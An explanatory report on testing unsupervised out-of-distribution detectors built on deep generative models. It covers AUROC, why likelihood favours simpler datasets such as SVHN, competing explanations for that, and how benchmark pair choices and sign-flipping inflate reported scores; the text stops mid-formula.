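# Fair comparison of unsupervised out-of-distribution detectors

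## What is an unsupervised out-of-distribution detector, and how is it tested?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different source than a machine-learning system's training data. It matters because neural networks seldom fail visibly on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a classifier trained on known bacteria will label a new species as one of them, often with high confidence. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) cites estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that are still unknown. A good detector would withhold such sequences from the classifier.

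An unsupervised out-of-distribution detector learns only from unlabelled examples of the normal kind, the in-distribution (ID) data, and must then recognise inputs that are not of that kind. Researchers have built many such detectors and rank them by how well each one tells one image dataset from another. It is hard to judge whether these rankings are fair, because the methods do not all start with the same resources.

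### The task

The designer gets N unlabelled inputs from some distribution and must produce a score function S(x), which turns any input into a single number, and a threshold λ. In *Resultant*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) classify x as in-distribution (ID) when S(x) is above λ and as out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. They note that people commonly set λ so that about 95% of ID data score above it. Other authors use the opposite sign convention. Below, a higher score always means "more anomalous".

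Most OOD detectors do need labels. They use a network trained to sort images into classes, and they score an image using something computed from that network, such as the probability it gives to its top class. The labels also determine what "out of distribution" means. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for classifier-based detectors, counts an image as OOD when its true category is not one of the classifier's classes, so a blurry photo of a dog is still ID for a classifier with a dog class. An unsupervised detector has no list of classes, so OOD has to be defined differently. Li and colleagues let OOD data differ from the training data in meaning, in statistics such as complexity, or in both, and under that definition the blurry photo could be ID or OOD.

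*Machine Learning* (2025), a review, uses "unsupervised" in a different sense, to describe the search for anomalies in an unlabelled test set of mostly normal examples. That problem has no clean training set, and this report does not cover its methods.

### Backbones and likelihood

Nearly all the detectors discussed here start from a deep generative model, a neural network that learns the distribution of its training data. A detector's backbone is the trained model it uses to compute its score. Four kinds of backbone appear repeatedly.

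An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN predicts each pixel of an image from the pixels before it in a fixed order. The log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the log-probabilities the model assigns to each pixel's actual value, $\log p(x) = \sum_d \log p(x_d \mid x_{<d})$.

A normalizing flow, usually Glow, learns an invertible map between images and vectors of Gaussian noise. To compute the density of an image x, the flow maps x back to its noise vector z and corrects for how much the map from noise to image stretches space there: $\log p(x) = \log p_Z(z) - \log|\det J(z)|$, where J is the matrix of that map's derivatives.

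A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that maps an image x to a distribution q(z|x) over a latent code z, and a decoder that reconstructs the image from the code. It gives only a lower bound on the log-likelihood, $\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(x \mid z)] - D_{KL}(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z))$. The first term is higher when the reconstruction is better, and the second penalizes q(z|x) for differing from a simple prior distribution p(z), usually a standard Gaussian. Hierarchical VAEs stack several layers of codes.

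A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images corrupted to various degrees, and it generates new images by starting from pure noise. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains that the model can also be treated as a continuous kind of flow, so it can be used to compute an image's likelihood. Many detectors instead add noise to a test image and measure how badly the model restores it.

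Likelihood here is a density. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) stress in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a density at a single point is not a probability and must be integrated over a region to give one. Raw densities of images are unwieldy numbers, so papers usually convert them to bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/D$, where D is the number of pixel values. Lower values mean higher likelihood. A 32×32 colour image has D = 3,072, and the Glow model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 averages 3.464 bits per dimension on that dataset's test images, or roughly 10,600 bits per image, compared with 24,576 for the raw pixels.

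Such figures are comparable only if the pixels have the same format. In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) report 0.42 bits per dimension on FashionMNIST, where Glow has 2.96. But they had reduced the pixels to black and white, so the difference does not mean that their VAE is seven times better.

The obvious detector flags inputs to which the model assigns low likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues found that this fails on some pairs of datasets, where a model trained on one dataset gives higher likelihood to images from the other. Much of the work since then has looked for a score that works on those pairs. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, still use a flow but check whether the noise vector it produces looks like typical noise. Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, combine a diffusion model's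 reconstruction error with a measure of how much its internal features change when the input changes slightly.

### The datasets

A backbone normally takes images of one fixed size, so the usual tests use either grey images at 28×28 pixels or colour images at 32×32. Li and colleagues describe most of the datasets below and resize every colour image to 32×32. The split sizes for SVHN come from *Towards Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

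| Dataset | Format in these tests | Content |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28 grey | Handwritten digits; 60,000 training and 10,000 test images |
| FashionMNIST | 28×28 grey | Clothing and accessories from a shop catalogue; 60,000 and 10,000 |
| Omniglot | 28×28 grey | 32,460 images of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets |
| SVHN | 32×32 colour | House numbers from Google Street View; 73,257 and 26,032 |
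| CIFAR-10 | 32×32 colour | Animals and vehicles in 10 classes; 50,000 and 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 32×32 colour | Objects and scenes in 100 classes; 50,000 and 10,000 |
| CelebA | 32×32 colour, resized | More than 200,000 celebrity faces |
| Textures | 32×32 colour, resized | Textured surfaces in real-world settings |
| Tiny ImageNet | 32×32 colour, resized | Photographs of many kinds of object |

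Zhang and colleagues class CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10, since all three datasets contain photographs of recognisable objects. SVHN and Textures are far-OOD and usually easier for a classifier-based detector to identify.

### The pairwise test

"A vs B" is the test in which A supplies the ID data and B the OOD data. For CIFAR-10 vs SVHN it runs like this:

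1. Train the backbone on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, ignoring the labels.
2. Compute the detector's score for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10.
3. Compute the same score for SVHN's test images, none of which the model has met before.
4. Measure how well the score separates the two groups.

Havtorn and colleagues balance the groups before the last step by keeping all of the smaller set and sampling the same number of images from the larger, which here gives 10,000 of each. Scoring the test split of A instead of its training split also matters, because models fit their training images slightly better and a detector could otherwise score higher by recognising those images. Glow, for example, averages 3.386 bits per dimension on the CIFAR-10 training images and 3.464 on the test images.

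SVHN vs CIFAR-10 is a separate test from CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and needs a second model, trained on house numbers. The two results can differ greatly. Using the plain likelihood of a VAE, Li and colleagues get 0.249 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.999 on the reverse, where 0.5 is guessing. Because each direction is a separate test, n datasets give n(n−1) tests. Javid and colleagues use four datasets and run all twelve.

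Dataset B stands in for everything the detector might encounter, which is a lot for one dataset to represent. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (2024) calls it a "surrogate". The test also measures whether the detector can tell which collection an image came from, rather than whether the image is strange. When collections overlap, an image can come from dataset B without being strange. Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR, and the Fisher-metric paper finds no meaningful semantic boundary between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet32, a shrunken version of the large ImageNet photo collection.

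### AUROC by hand

The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen ID input.

Suppose four ID images score 1, 2, 4 and 6, and four OOD images score 3, 5, 7 and 8. There are 16 ways to pair an OOD image with an ID image. The OOD score of 3 beats two ID scores, 5 beats three, and 7 and 8 beat all four. That makes 13 wins out of 16, so the AUROC is 0.81. (A tie would count as half a win.)

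A worse detector might give ID scores of 4, 5, 7 and 8 and OOD scores of 1, 2, 3 and 6. The OOD score is higher in only 2 of the 16 pairs (6 against 4 and 6 against 5), which gives 0.125. Guessing would give about 0.5. This detector scores lower because it separates the groups fairly well but ranks them the wrong way round. In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) report an even lower value of 0.083 for Glow's likelihood on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, which means that a random SVHN image looks more anomalous than a random CIFAR-10 image about one time in twelve.

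Reversing the sign of the score would give 0.917, but nobody can pick the right sign without knowing the OOD data. The CIFAR-10 VAE of Li and colleagues scores 0.249 against SVHN and 0.718 against random noise, so reversing its sign would raise the SVHN figure to 0.751 but lower the noise figure to 0.282.

The curve in the name comes from varying the threshold. Each setting catches some share of the OOD inputs, the true positive rate (TPR), and wrongly flags some share of the ID inputs, the false positive rate (FPR). In the first example, a threshold of 4.5 catches three of the four OOD images and wrongly flags one ID image, the one with a score of 6, so the FPR at 75% TPR is 25%. Catching the last OOD image requires a threshold below 3, which also flags the ID image with a score of 4 and doubles the FPR to 50%.

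Papers report the FPR at a fixed TPR in this way, usually at 80% or 95%, and the example shows why an FPR measured at one shouldn't be compared with an FPR measured at the other. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports CIFAR-10 vs SVHN at 95% TPR in one table and at 80% in the next, to allow comparison with the figure that Ren and colleagues had published.

An FPR of this kind is measured at one threshold, and finding that threshold requires OOD examples, which the operator of a deployed detector doesn't have. Havtorn and colleagues suggest that the operator instead set the threshold by choosing a tolerable rate of false alarms on ID data. AUROC doesn't require a threshold because it depends only on the order of the scores, so p(x) and log p(x) give identical results. Even when a detector has a high AUROC, the operator still has to find a threshold before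 using it.

Computing an AUROC is also awkward for a detector with two thresholds. Kamkari and colleagues flag an image if its likelihood is low or if the model's density around it has unusually few dimensions. For each FPR, they plot the best TPR that any pair of thresholds reaches, and they treat the area under this curve as directly comparable with an ordinary AUROC. This seems a little generous to their detector, because choosing the best pair requires access to the OOD images.

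### What "fully unsupervised" covers

In the strict sense, a fully unsupervised detector uses only unlabelled ID training data and a model trained on it, with no labels, OOD examples or other outside information. Papers define "unsupervised" differently, and sometimes classify the same method differently.

Ren and colleagues compare the likelihood from the main model with that from a second model trained on randomly corrupted ID images. They tuned the amount of corruption on OOD images, using letters for FashionMNIST vs MNIST and greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Havtorn and colleagues list this method among those that use prior knowledge of OOD data. Kamkari and colleagues describe it as fully unsupervised, but mark it in their results as using an auxiliary model.

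Havtorn and colleagues call their detector fully unsupervised too. It bypasses k latent layers, and they report results for whichever k gave the highest AUROC on each OOD dataset. On the strict reading, choosing k this way leaks a little information about the OOD data. Javid and colleagues define the unsupervised setting as "only unlabeled ID data" and then claim the best average among fully unsupervised methods. Their table includes the method of Serrà and colleagues, which relies on an image compressor, and DDPM-OOD, a reconstruction method that Kamkari and colleagues do not count as fully unsupervised because it relies on a pre-trained encoder.

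So a single column of scores can hold quite different bundles of resources. Here are some of the results that Li and colleagues give for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, all with VAEs as backbones:

| Detector | What it uses besides one VAE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Nothing | 0.249 |
| Likelihood Ratio | A second model, trained on corrupted images | 0.298 |
| Input Complexity | The PNG image compressor | 0.757 |
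| WAIC | Four more VAEs | 0.943 |
| Resultant | A network fitted to the latent codes, and a compression-based complexity measure | 0.945 |

Extra resources do not guarantee a high score, as the second row shows. But the difference between Resultant's 0.945 and Input Complexity's 0.757 cannot establish whether Resultant is based on a better idea, because Resultant has its own complexity measure and an additional trained network.

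## Why do models trained on CIFAR-10 or FashionMNIST prefer SVHN or MNIST?

Nalisnick and colleagues reported in 2018 that plain likelihood fails on these pairs, and Hyunsun Choi and Eric Jang independently reported the same failure for Glow at about the same time. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and many later detectors are based on one of the proposed explanations.

### The 2018 experiment

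Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow models on four datasets and measured the average bits per dimension on test images.

| Test images | Glow trained on the same dataset | Glow trained on the other dataset of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.464 | Histogram only |
| SVHN | 2.057 | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.958 | Histogram only |
| MNIST | 1.262 | 1.833 |

Under the CIFAR-10 model, SVHN takes 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10. Over all 3,072 dimensions, the gap is about 3,300 bits per image, which is a density ratio of roughly 10^994. For FashionMNIST vs MNIST, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension over 784 dimensions, or 882 bits per image.

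The histograms show the whole SVHN distribution shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few odd images could not have produced these averages. The problem does not occur when the datasets are swapped. A Glow trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 lower likelihood than SVHN, and a Glow trained on MNIST gives FashionMNIST lower likelihood than MNIST.

Nalisnick and colleagues found the same ordering on both pairs with a PixelCNN and a VAE, so it isn't specific to Glow. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows barely changed the gap, and stopping the training early would not have helped, since SVHN had the higher likelihood at every stage. SVHN also kept the higher likelihood when they built a Glow in which the term in the likelihood that corrects for stretching is the same for every image. They had suspected this term because it was what gave SVHN the higher likelihood in the original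 Glow.

The most telling check used artificial images. The CIFAR-10 model assigns 0.589 bits per dimension to a uniform grey image and 15.773 to random noise. SVHN and CIFAR-10 fall between these values, with SVHN lower, so smoother images seem to get higher likelihood.

Nalisnick and colleagues offered a partial explanation based on variance. SVHN's pixel values have about the same mean as CIFAR-10's but vary less in all three colour channels, so SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. For the Glow with the constant stretching term, they derived an approximation in which the dataset with the smaller variance gets the higher likelihood, whatever the model's parameters. Pulling an image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood, as the approximation predicts. However, the derivation doesn't cover ordinary Glow, and the approximation ignores how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, so shuffling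 the pixels of every image in the same way wouldn't change its result.

### How widespread the effect is

Kamkari and colleagues computed likelihood-only AUROCs for 32 ordered pairs, using a more recent type of flow and a diffusion model. Here is a selection:

| A vs B | Flow | Diffusion | Flow, B vs A | Diffusion, B vs A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.063 | 0.064 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
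| CIFAR-100 vs SVHN | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.986 | 0.996 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.146 | 0.087 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Tiny ImageNet vs SVHN | 0.154 | 0.219 | 0.989 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST vs MNIST | 0.073 | 0.240 | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| FashionMNIST vs Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.952 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.391 | 0.360 | 0.921 | 0.877 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.528 | 0.490 | 0.470 |

The flow scores below 0.5 on 13 of the 32 pairs and the diffusion model on 11. Models trained on any of the other four colour datasets are poor at detecting SVHN, but models trained on SVHN detect all four well. The usual rule is that likelihood fails when the OOD data is simpler than the ID data. When neither dataset is simpler, as with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, likelihood does about as well as chance.

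The rule has exceptions. Omniglot's thin pen strokes on a plain background are surely simpler than clothing, and the flow fails on FashionMNIST vs Omniglot, but the diffusion model gets 0.952. The diffusion model also used images enlarged to 32×32, so the backbone isn't the only difference. Whether a pair is pathological therefore depends partly on the model and can't be determined from the datasets alone.

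### Entropy

Why would simplicity matter to a model that has only ever trained on complicated images? Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. If data come from a distribution Q, the average log-likelihood that a model $p_\theta$ gives them is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim Q}[\log p_\theta(x)] = -D_{KL}(Q \,\|\, p_\theta) - H(Q).$$

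H(Q) is the entropy of Q, which measures how unpredictable the data are and does not depend on the model. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average extra code length needed to encode samples from Q with the model instead of Q itself, and it is never negative. OOD data should have a large divergence, but if their entropy is low enough, they can still have a higher average likelihood than the ID data, even when the model fits the ID data perfectly.

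The Glow figures give a rough idea of the size of each effect. SVHN takes 2.057 bits per dimension under its own model and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model, so using the wrong model adds only 0.332. CIFAR-10 takes 3.464 under its own model, 1.407 more than SVHN does under its own, because SVHN is simpler. Under the CIFAR-10 model, SVHN therefore takes 1.075 fewer bits per dimension than CIFAR-10 (1.407 − 0.332). These figures can't separate the two effects exactly, because a trained model's bits per dimension are only an upper bound on the entropy. When the model is trained on SVHN instead, both effects raise the bits per dimension of CIFAR-10, which is more complicated and is now the OOD data, and this explains the asymmetry.

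The identity is about averages, so it doesn't guarantee that most SVHN images have higher log-likelihoods than most CIFAR-10 images. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem use Chebyshev's inequality to bound how often this happens. Let μ and σ be the mean and standard deviation of the difference in log-likelihood between an OOD image and an ID image. If μ is positive, the OOD image has the higher log-likelihood with probability at least 1 − σ²/μ². For example, if μ = 3σ, the probability is at least 8/9.

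Kim and Yoon (2026) provide more recent support in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, then added Gaussian noise to only the SVHN images, which raises their entropy. The AUROC rose steadily with the noise and was close to 1 once the standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. This wouldn't work as a detector, since it requires knowing which images are OOD, but it shows that a little noise is enough to reverse the ordering.

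They then made the amount of noise depend on how closely a test image resembles the ID images, according to a separate network. The method worked about as well when they gave the flow only the noise, without the image. Kim and Yoon conclude that entropy affects the ordering more than image content does. But their result doesn't isolate entropy as the cause. Noise also destroys the smoothness that lets a model predict a pixel from its neighbours, so local pixel patterns could also explain the result.

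A bigger problem with the entropy explanation is that samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution would presumably never include a house number. A perfect model would then give SVHN images a density of zero, making the KL divergence infinite and the average log-likelihood minus infinity. No difference in entropy could compensate for that. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede this and accept that poor model fit may be part of the explanation. A full explanation therefore has to cover why the penalty for using the wrong model is only a third of a bit per dimension.

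### Typical sets

Some researchers have argued that the model may be right to assign these images higher likelihood, and that the mistake is to expect high-likelihood inputs to be common. For example, if a biased coin lands heads 75% of the time, the single most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails is nearly a trillion times less probable. But there are about 2 × 10²³ such sequences, so 100 flips usually give close to 75 heads and essentially never give all heads. The sequences whose log-probability is close to the average form the typical set, which holds nearly all of the probability.

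On this view, SVHN images are like the all-heads sequence because they have high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution but are too few to appear in samples. Nalisnick and co-authors later used this idea to build a test that flags inputs with unusually high or unusually low likelihood.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) raise several objections in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. The first is that the hypothesis requires SVHN's house numbers to be possible samples from the CIFAR-10 distribution, in which case no method could separate the two datasets perfectly. But this only shows that the error rate would be above zero, and it could be far too small to notice.

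They also show that, when the distributions overlap in this way, a worse model can be a better detector. They treated a pre-trained Glow as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second Glow fit worse than the first (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but detected CelebA better (AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96). If real image distributions overlap in this way, improving the model does not guarantee better detection.

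Their last objection to methods that rely on typicality alone seems the strongest. Take the typical set of the coin, remove one sequence with 75 heads and put the all-heads sequence in its place. The new set is the same size as the old one and slightly more probable. So the typical set can't be the right boundary between normal and strange just because it is small and holds most of the probability. In practice, a typicality test also misses any OOD data whose likelihoods match those of the ID data, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem and others have pointed out.

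### Poor fit in places that hardly matter

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prefer a simpler explanation, that the models estimate density incorrectly. They assume that CIFAR-10 and SVHN don't overlap, which they admit nobody can test, so any density a CIFAR-10 model gives to a house number is an error. One objection is that a model this wrong should sometimes generate house numbers, but these models never seem to.

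They answer with a small example. Suppose the true distribution is uniform over a million items, and the OOD data consist of 10,000 other items. Now take a model that moves 1% of its probability from the first group to the second:

- Each ID item has a probability of 0.99/1,000,000, or 0.99 × 10⁻⁶.
- Each OOD item has a probability of 0.01/10,000, or 1 × 10⁻⁶.

Every OOD item is now more probable than every ID item, but 99% of the model's samples are correct. The average log-likelihood on ID data falls by only about 0.01, from −13.8155. If there are just 100 OOD items, moving 0.01% of the probability to them is enough, and the average log-likelihood falls by about 0.0001. A researcher looking at samples and test likelihoods would think the model was excellent.

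Maximum likelihood training does little to prevent such errors. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density with identical values on the training images and values as high as you like on any finite set of other images. Both densities have the same likelihood on the training set, so the architecture and training procedure determine which one the model learns.

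Flows have the capacity to assign lower likelihood to OOD data than to in-distribution data. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to raise the likelihood of one dataset and lower that of another, it separated the two regardless of which dataset's likelihood was raised. This training requires having the OOD data in advance.

### High density with little probability

Kamkari and colleagues explain how the same thing can happen with continuous data, where a region can much more easily have high density but little probability. Their central concept is local intrinsic dimension (LID), the number of independent directions in which one can move from a point while staying among the data. A point on a circle drawn on a sheet of paper has an LID of 1, although the sheet has two dimensions. Smooth, simple images should have a lower LID than busy ones, since there are fewer ways to vary them.

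Their illustration is a model in three dimensions made of two Gaussian clouds far apart. The ID cloud is a flat pancake, with standard deviations of σ, σ and ε, where ε is tiny. The OOD cloud is a thin needle, with standard deviations of ε, σ and ε. Let σ = 1 and ε = 0.0001, and give the needle a weight of 0.001. The density at the centre of each cloud is its weight divided by $(2\pi)^{3/2}$ (about 15.75) and by the three standard deviations:

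$$p(\mu_{\text{in}}) \approx \frac{0.999}{15.75 \times 1 \times 1 \times 0.0001} \approx 634$$

$$p(\mu_{\text{out}}) \approx \frac{0.001}{15.75 \times 0.0001 \times 1 \times 0.0001} \approx 6{,}349$$

The density is ten times higher at the centre of the needle, but only one sample in a thousand comes from there. This is possible because the needle has one dimension fewer, which makes its volume 10,000 times smaller.

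The effect can be far more extreme in images, because each missing dimension multiplies the density by another factor of σ/ε. Even if σ/ε were only 10, a cloud with 100 fewer dimensions could hold 10⁻⁹⁹ of the probability, too little for anyone ever to see a sample from it, and still have ten times the density.

Kamkari and colleagues tested this on real models by estimating the LID around each image. For a flow, they count the directions in which the map from noise to image stretches space by more than a threshold. Flagging images with a low LID gives an AUROC of 0.936 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.014 with the datasets swapped, so the simpler dataset does have the lower LID under both models. However, the estimate is sensitive to the threshold, which they calibrated on the training data. With fixed thresholds, the AUROC of their full detector, which combines LID with likelihood, fell from 0.936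 to about 0.73. On CIFAR-10 vs CelebA, the full detector only reaches 0.655, so low dimension seems to explain less of the failure there.

They reject poor fit as the cause because the failure got worse when they replaced the ID test images with samples from the model itself. For example, the flow trained on MNIST separates real MNIST images from FashionMNIST perfectly, with a score of 1.000, but scores only 0.007 when its own generated digits replace the real ones.

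This seems to measure something different from what they need. If the model fitted MNIST well, its samples would have about the same likelihoods as real digits, and these results show that they don't. Kamkari and colleagues also accept that the model departs from the true distribution in a region of small volume around the OOD data, which is very close to what Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath mean by estimation error. Much of the dispute is over what to call a good model, since a model can put its probability in the right places and still have badly wrong densities elsewhere.

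### Local pixel patterns

None of this explains why the misplaced density falls on house numbers in particular. The best evidence on this comes from looking at what the models learn.

Kirichenko and colleagues studied flows built from coupling layers, such as Glow and the earlier RealNVP. Each layer splits the pixels into two groups and leaves the first unchanged. A network computes a shift t and a scale s from the first group, and the layer replaces each pixel x in the second group with (x + t)·exp(s). The log-likelihood rises with the sum of the scales. But a large scale also pushes the output far from zero, where the Gaussian density is low, unless x + t is close to zero. So the likelihood is high when −t is a good prediction of x, meaning the network can predict the second group of pixels from the first.

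With the usual checkerboard split, every missing pixel has known neighbours, and neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A network trained on clothing can therefore fill in a handwritten digit just as accurately. It does best on large patches of one colour, which are common in SVHN and MNIST.

If this explanation is right, making it harder for the flow to copy from neighbouring pixels should improve detection. Kirichenko and colleagues added a narrow bottleneck to the network inside each coupling layer, and the flow trained on FashionMNIST then gave MNIST lower likelihood than FashionMNIST. The same change narrowed the gap between CelebA and SVHN but did not quite close it.

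Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, replaced Glow's convolutions, which process small neighbourhoods of pixels, with fully connected layers. The AUROC on FashionMNIST vs MNIST rose from 0.15 to 0.81, but the fit got much worse, from 2.9 to 4.8 bits per dimension. Convolutions seem to make these networks better at modelling images but make their likelihoods worse at out-of-distribution detection.

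Schirrmeister and colleagues also found that Glow models trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and a large general image collection rank images almost identically, with rank correlations above 0.96 for every pair of models. A small Glow trained only on 8×8 patches gives nearly the same ranking as the full one. Even a simple histogram of how much each pixel differs from the average of its neighbours gives a correlation above 0.83.

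The most direct test is in Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021), *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*. They compared an ordinary PixelCNN with a version that predicts each pixel only from earlier pixels at most three rows or columns away. The samples from this local version have plausible textures but depict nothing recognisable. These are the bits per dimension after training on CIFAR-10:

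| Test images | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |

By learning larger structures, the full model saves 0.13 bits per dimension over the local model on CIFAR-10, or about 400 bits per image, but it saves nothing on SVHN. That saving is the part of the likelihood that could identify SVHN images as out-of-distribution. It is outweighed by the effect of smoothness, because the local model alone needs 1.12 fewer bits per dimension for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, or about 3,400 fewer bits per image.

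The CelebA row also differs from Kamkari and colleagues' results. CelebA gets a lower average likelihood than CIFAR-10 here, but their two models tend to give it a higher one. This may be because they used a version of CelebA cropped closely around the face, which removes most of the background.

Local patterns have the best experimental support of any explanation for flows and PixelCNNs, because changing what the network can learn from neighbouring pixels changes the result. This explanation is also compatible with most of the others, since smooth images have low entropy and few dimensions, and a model that assigns high likelihood to smooth images everywhere fits poorly outside its training data. Comparable explanations for diffusion models are scarce. Kamkari and colleagues note that the work on flows doesn't conclusively explain why diffusion models fail on many of the same dataset pairs.

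### How these pairs became the standard test

Nalisnick and colleagues were studying a surprising failure, and CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and FashionMNIST vs MNIST were good examples of it. Later researchers wanted to fix the failure, so they tested their detectors on the same pairs. Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh, for instance, picked four pairs with a reputation for being difficult. The pairs became a benchmark because one baseline, plain likelihood, does badly on them.

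Likelihood already detects OOD inputs almost perfectly on many dataset pairs. Kamkari and colleagues observe that papers often leave these pairs out as too easy, even though some corrected scores do worse on them than likelihood does. The pairs that remain are an odd sample of the inputs a detector might face. The choice of pairs matters because, as Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove, for every score there is some OOD distribution on which it does no better than guessing.

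The choice of dataset pairs can make a method look much better than it is. As an extreme example, the negated likelihood of Kamkari and colleagues' flow would score 0.937 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.927 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST, but 0.013 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10 and 0.000 on MNIST vs FashionMNIST.

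## Does a high score on these pairs show that a detector works?

Likelihood with its sign flipped is a bad detector, but it scores well on the tests papers usually report, even as well as detectors designed to fix likelihood.

Kamkari and colleagues ran several detectors on the same trained flows. The table below averages each detector's AUROC over two sets of four tests. Plain likelihood fails on the first set (FashionMNIST vs MNIST, FashionMNIST vs Omniglot, CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and CIFAR-10 vs CelebA) and does well on the second (MNIST vs FashionMNIST, MNIST vs Omniglot, SVHN vs CIFAR-10 and SVHN vs CelebA). The flipped row is 1 minus the likelihood row.

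| Detector | Tests where likelihood fails | Tests where it does well |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Flipped likelihood | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Gradient norm (how steeply the log-likelihood changes around the image) | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Complexity correction | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Likelihood and intrinsic dimension together | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Flipped likelihood would tie for first in a paper that reported only the first column. It would rank first in a paper that reported only CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, with 0.937 against 0.936 for Kamkari and colleagues' own detector (last row).

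Flipped likelihood does well there because whoever flips the sign already knows that the OOD images will be simpler than the ID images, which is information about the OOD data even if the detector never processes an OOD image. A serious detector can depend on the same knowledge less obviously. For example, intrinsic dimension alone scores 0.951 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST but 0.006 on the reverse, because it flags images with low intrinsic dimension. Someone who had run only the first test would have seen no reason to combine intrinsic dimension with likelihood.

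### Testing both directions

Suppose a detector ignores its training data and scores each image by, for example, its brightness. If SVHN images score higher than CIFAR-10 images in 94% of pairs, then CIFAR-10 images score higher in the other 6%. The AUROCs for A vs B and B vs A therefore add up to 1 and average exactly 0.5, even if one of them is high. A detector can average more than 0.5 only if its scores depend on its training data.

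By this measure, a flow learns very little that helps its likelihood distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN. The likelihood's two AUROCs, 0.063 and 0.987, average 0.525. This fits what Schirrmeister and colleagues found, that Glow models rank images in nearly the same order whichever dataset they were trained on. Intrinsic dimension alone averages 0.475.

Li and colleagues tested VAE-based detectors on five pairs that are hard for likelihood, and then on five "reverse verification" tests. These are their results for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with the average added:

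| Detector | CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.249 | 0.999 | 0.62 |
| Likelihood Ratio | 0.298 | 0.979 | 0.64 |
| Adaptive likelihood ratio | 0.942 | 0.347 | 0.64 |
| Havtorn and colleagues' detector | 0.891 | 0.642 | 0.77 |
| Input Complexity | 0.757 | 0.993 | 0.88 |
| Likelihood Regret | 0.855 | 0.948 | 0.90 |
| WAIC | 0.943 | 0.969 | 0.96 |
| Resultant | 0.945 | 0.999 | 0.97 |

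On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the adaptive likelihood ratio is within 0.003 of the best detector, but it is hardly better than plain likelihood when the reverse direction, with SVHN as the in-distribution dataset, is also counted. Its results on CIFAR-100 and SVHN also depend on the direction, with a score of 0.867 in one and 0.360 in the other.

The adaptive ratio is a later version of Havtorn and colleagues' detector. Both subtract from the log-likelihood a second estimate that skips some of the model's latent layers. This widens the gap between ID and OOD images if the second estimate is higher for the OOD images, and narrows it if the estimate is lower. When SVHN supplies the ID data, the ID images are the simple ones, and the second estimate is probably higher for them. Subtracting it then removes the difference that made likelihood alone an almost perfect detector.

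Kamkari and colleagues looked at this trade-off more systematically. Both the complexity correction and the likelihood ratio compute a score of the form

$$\xi(x) = \log p_\theta(x) + \lambda\, m(x),$$

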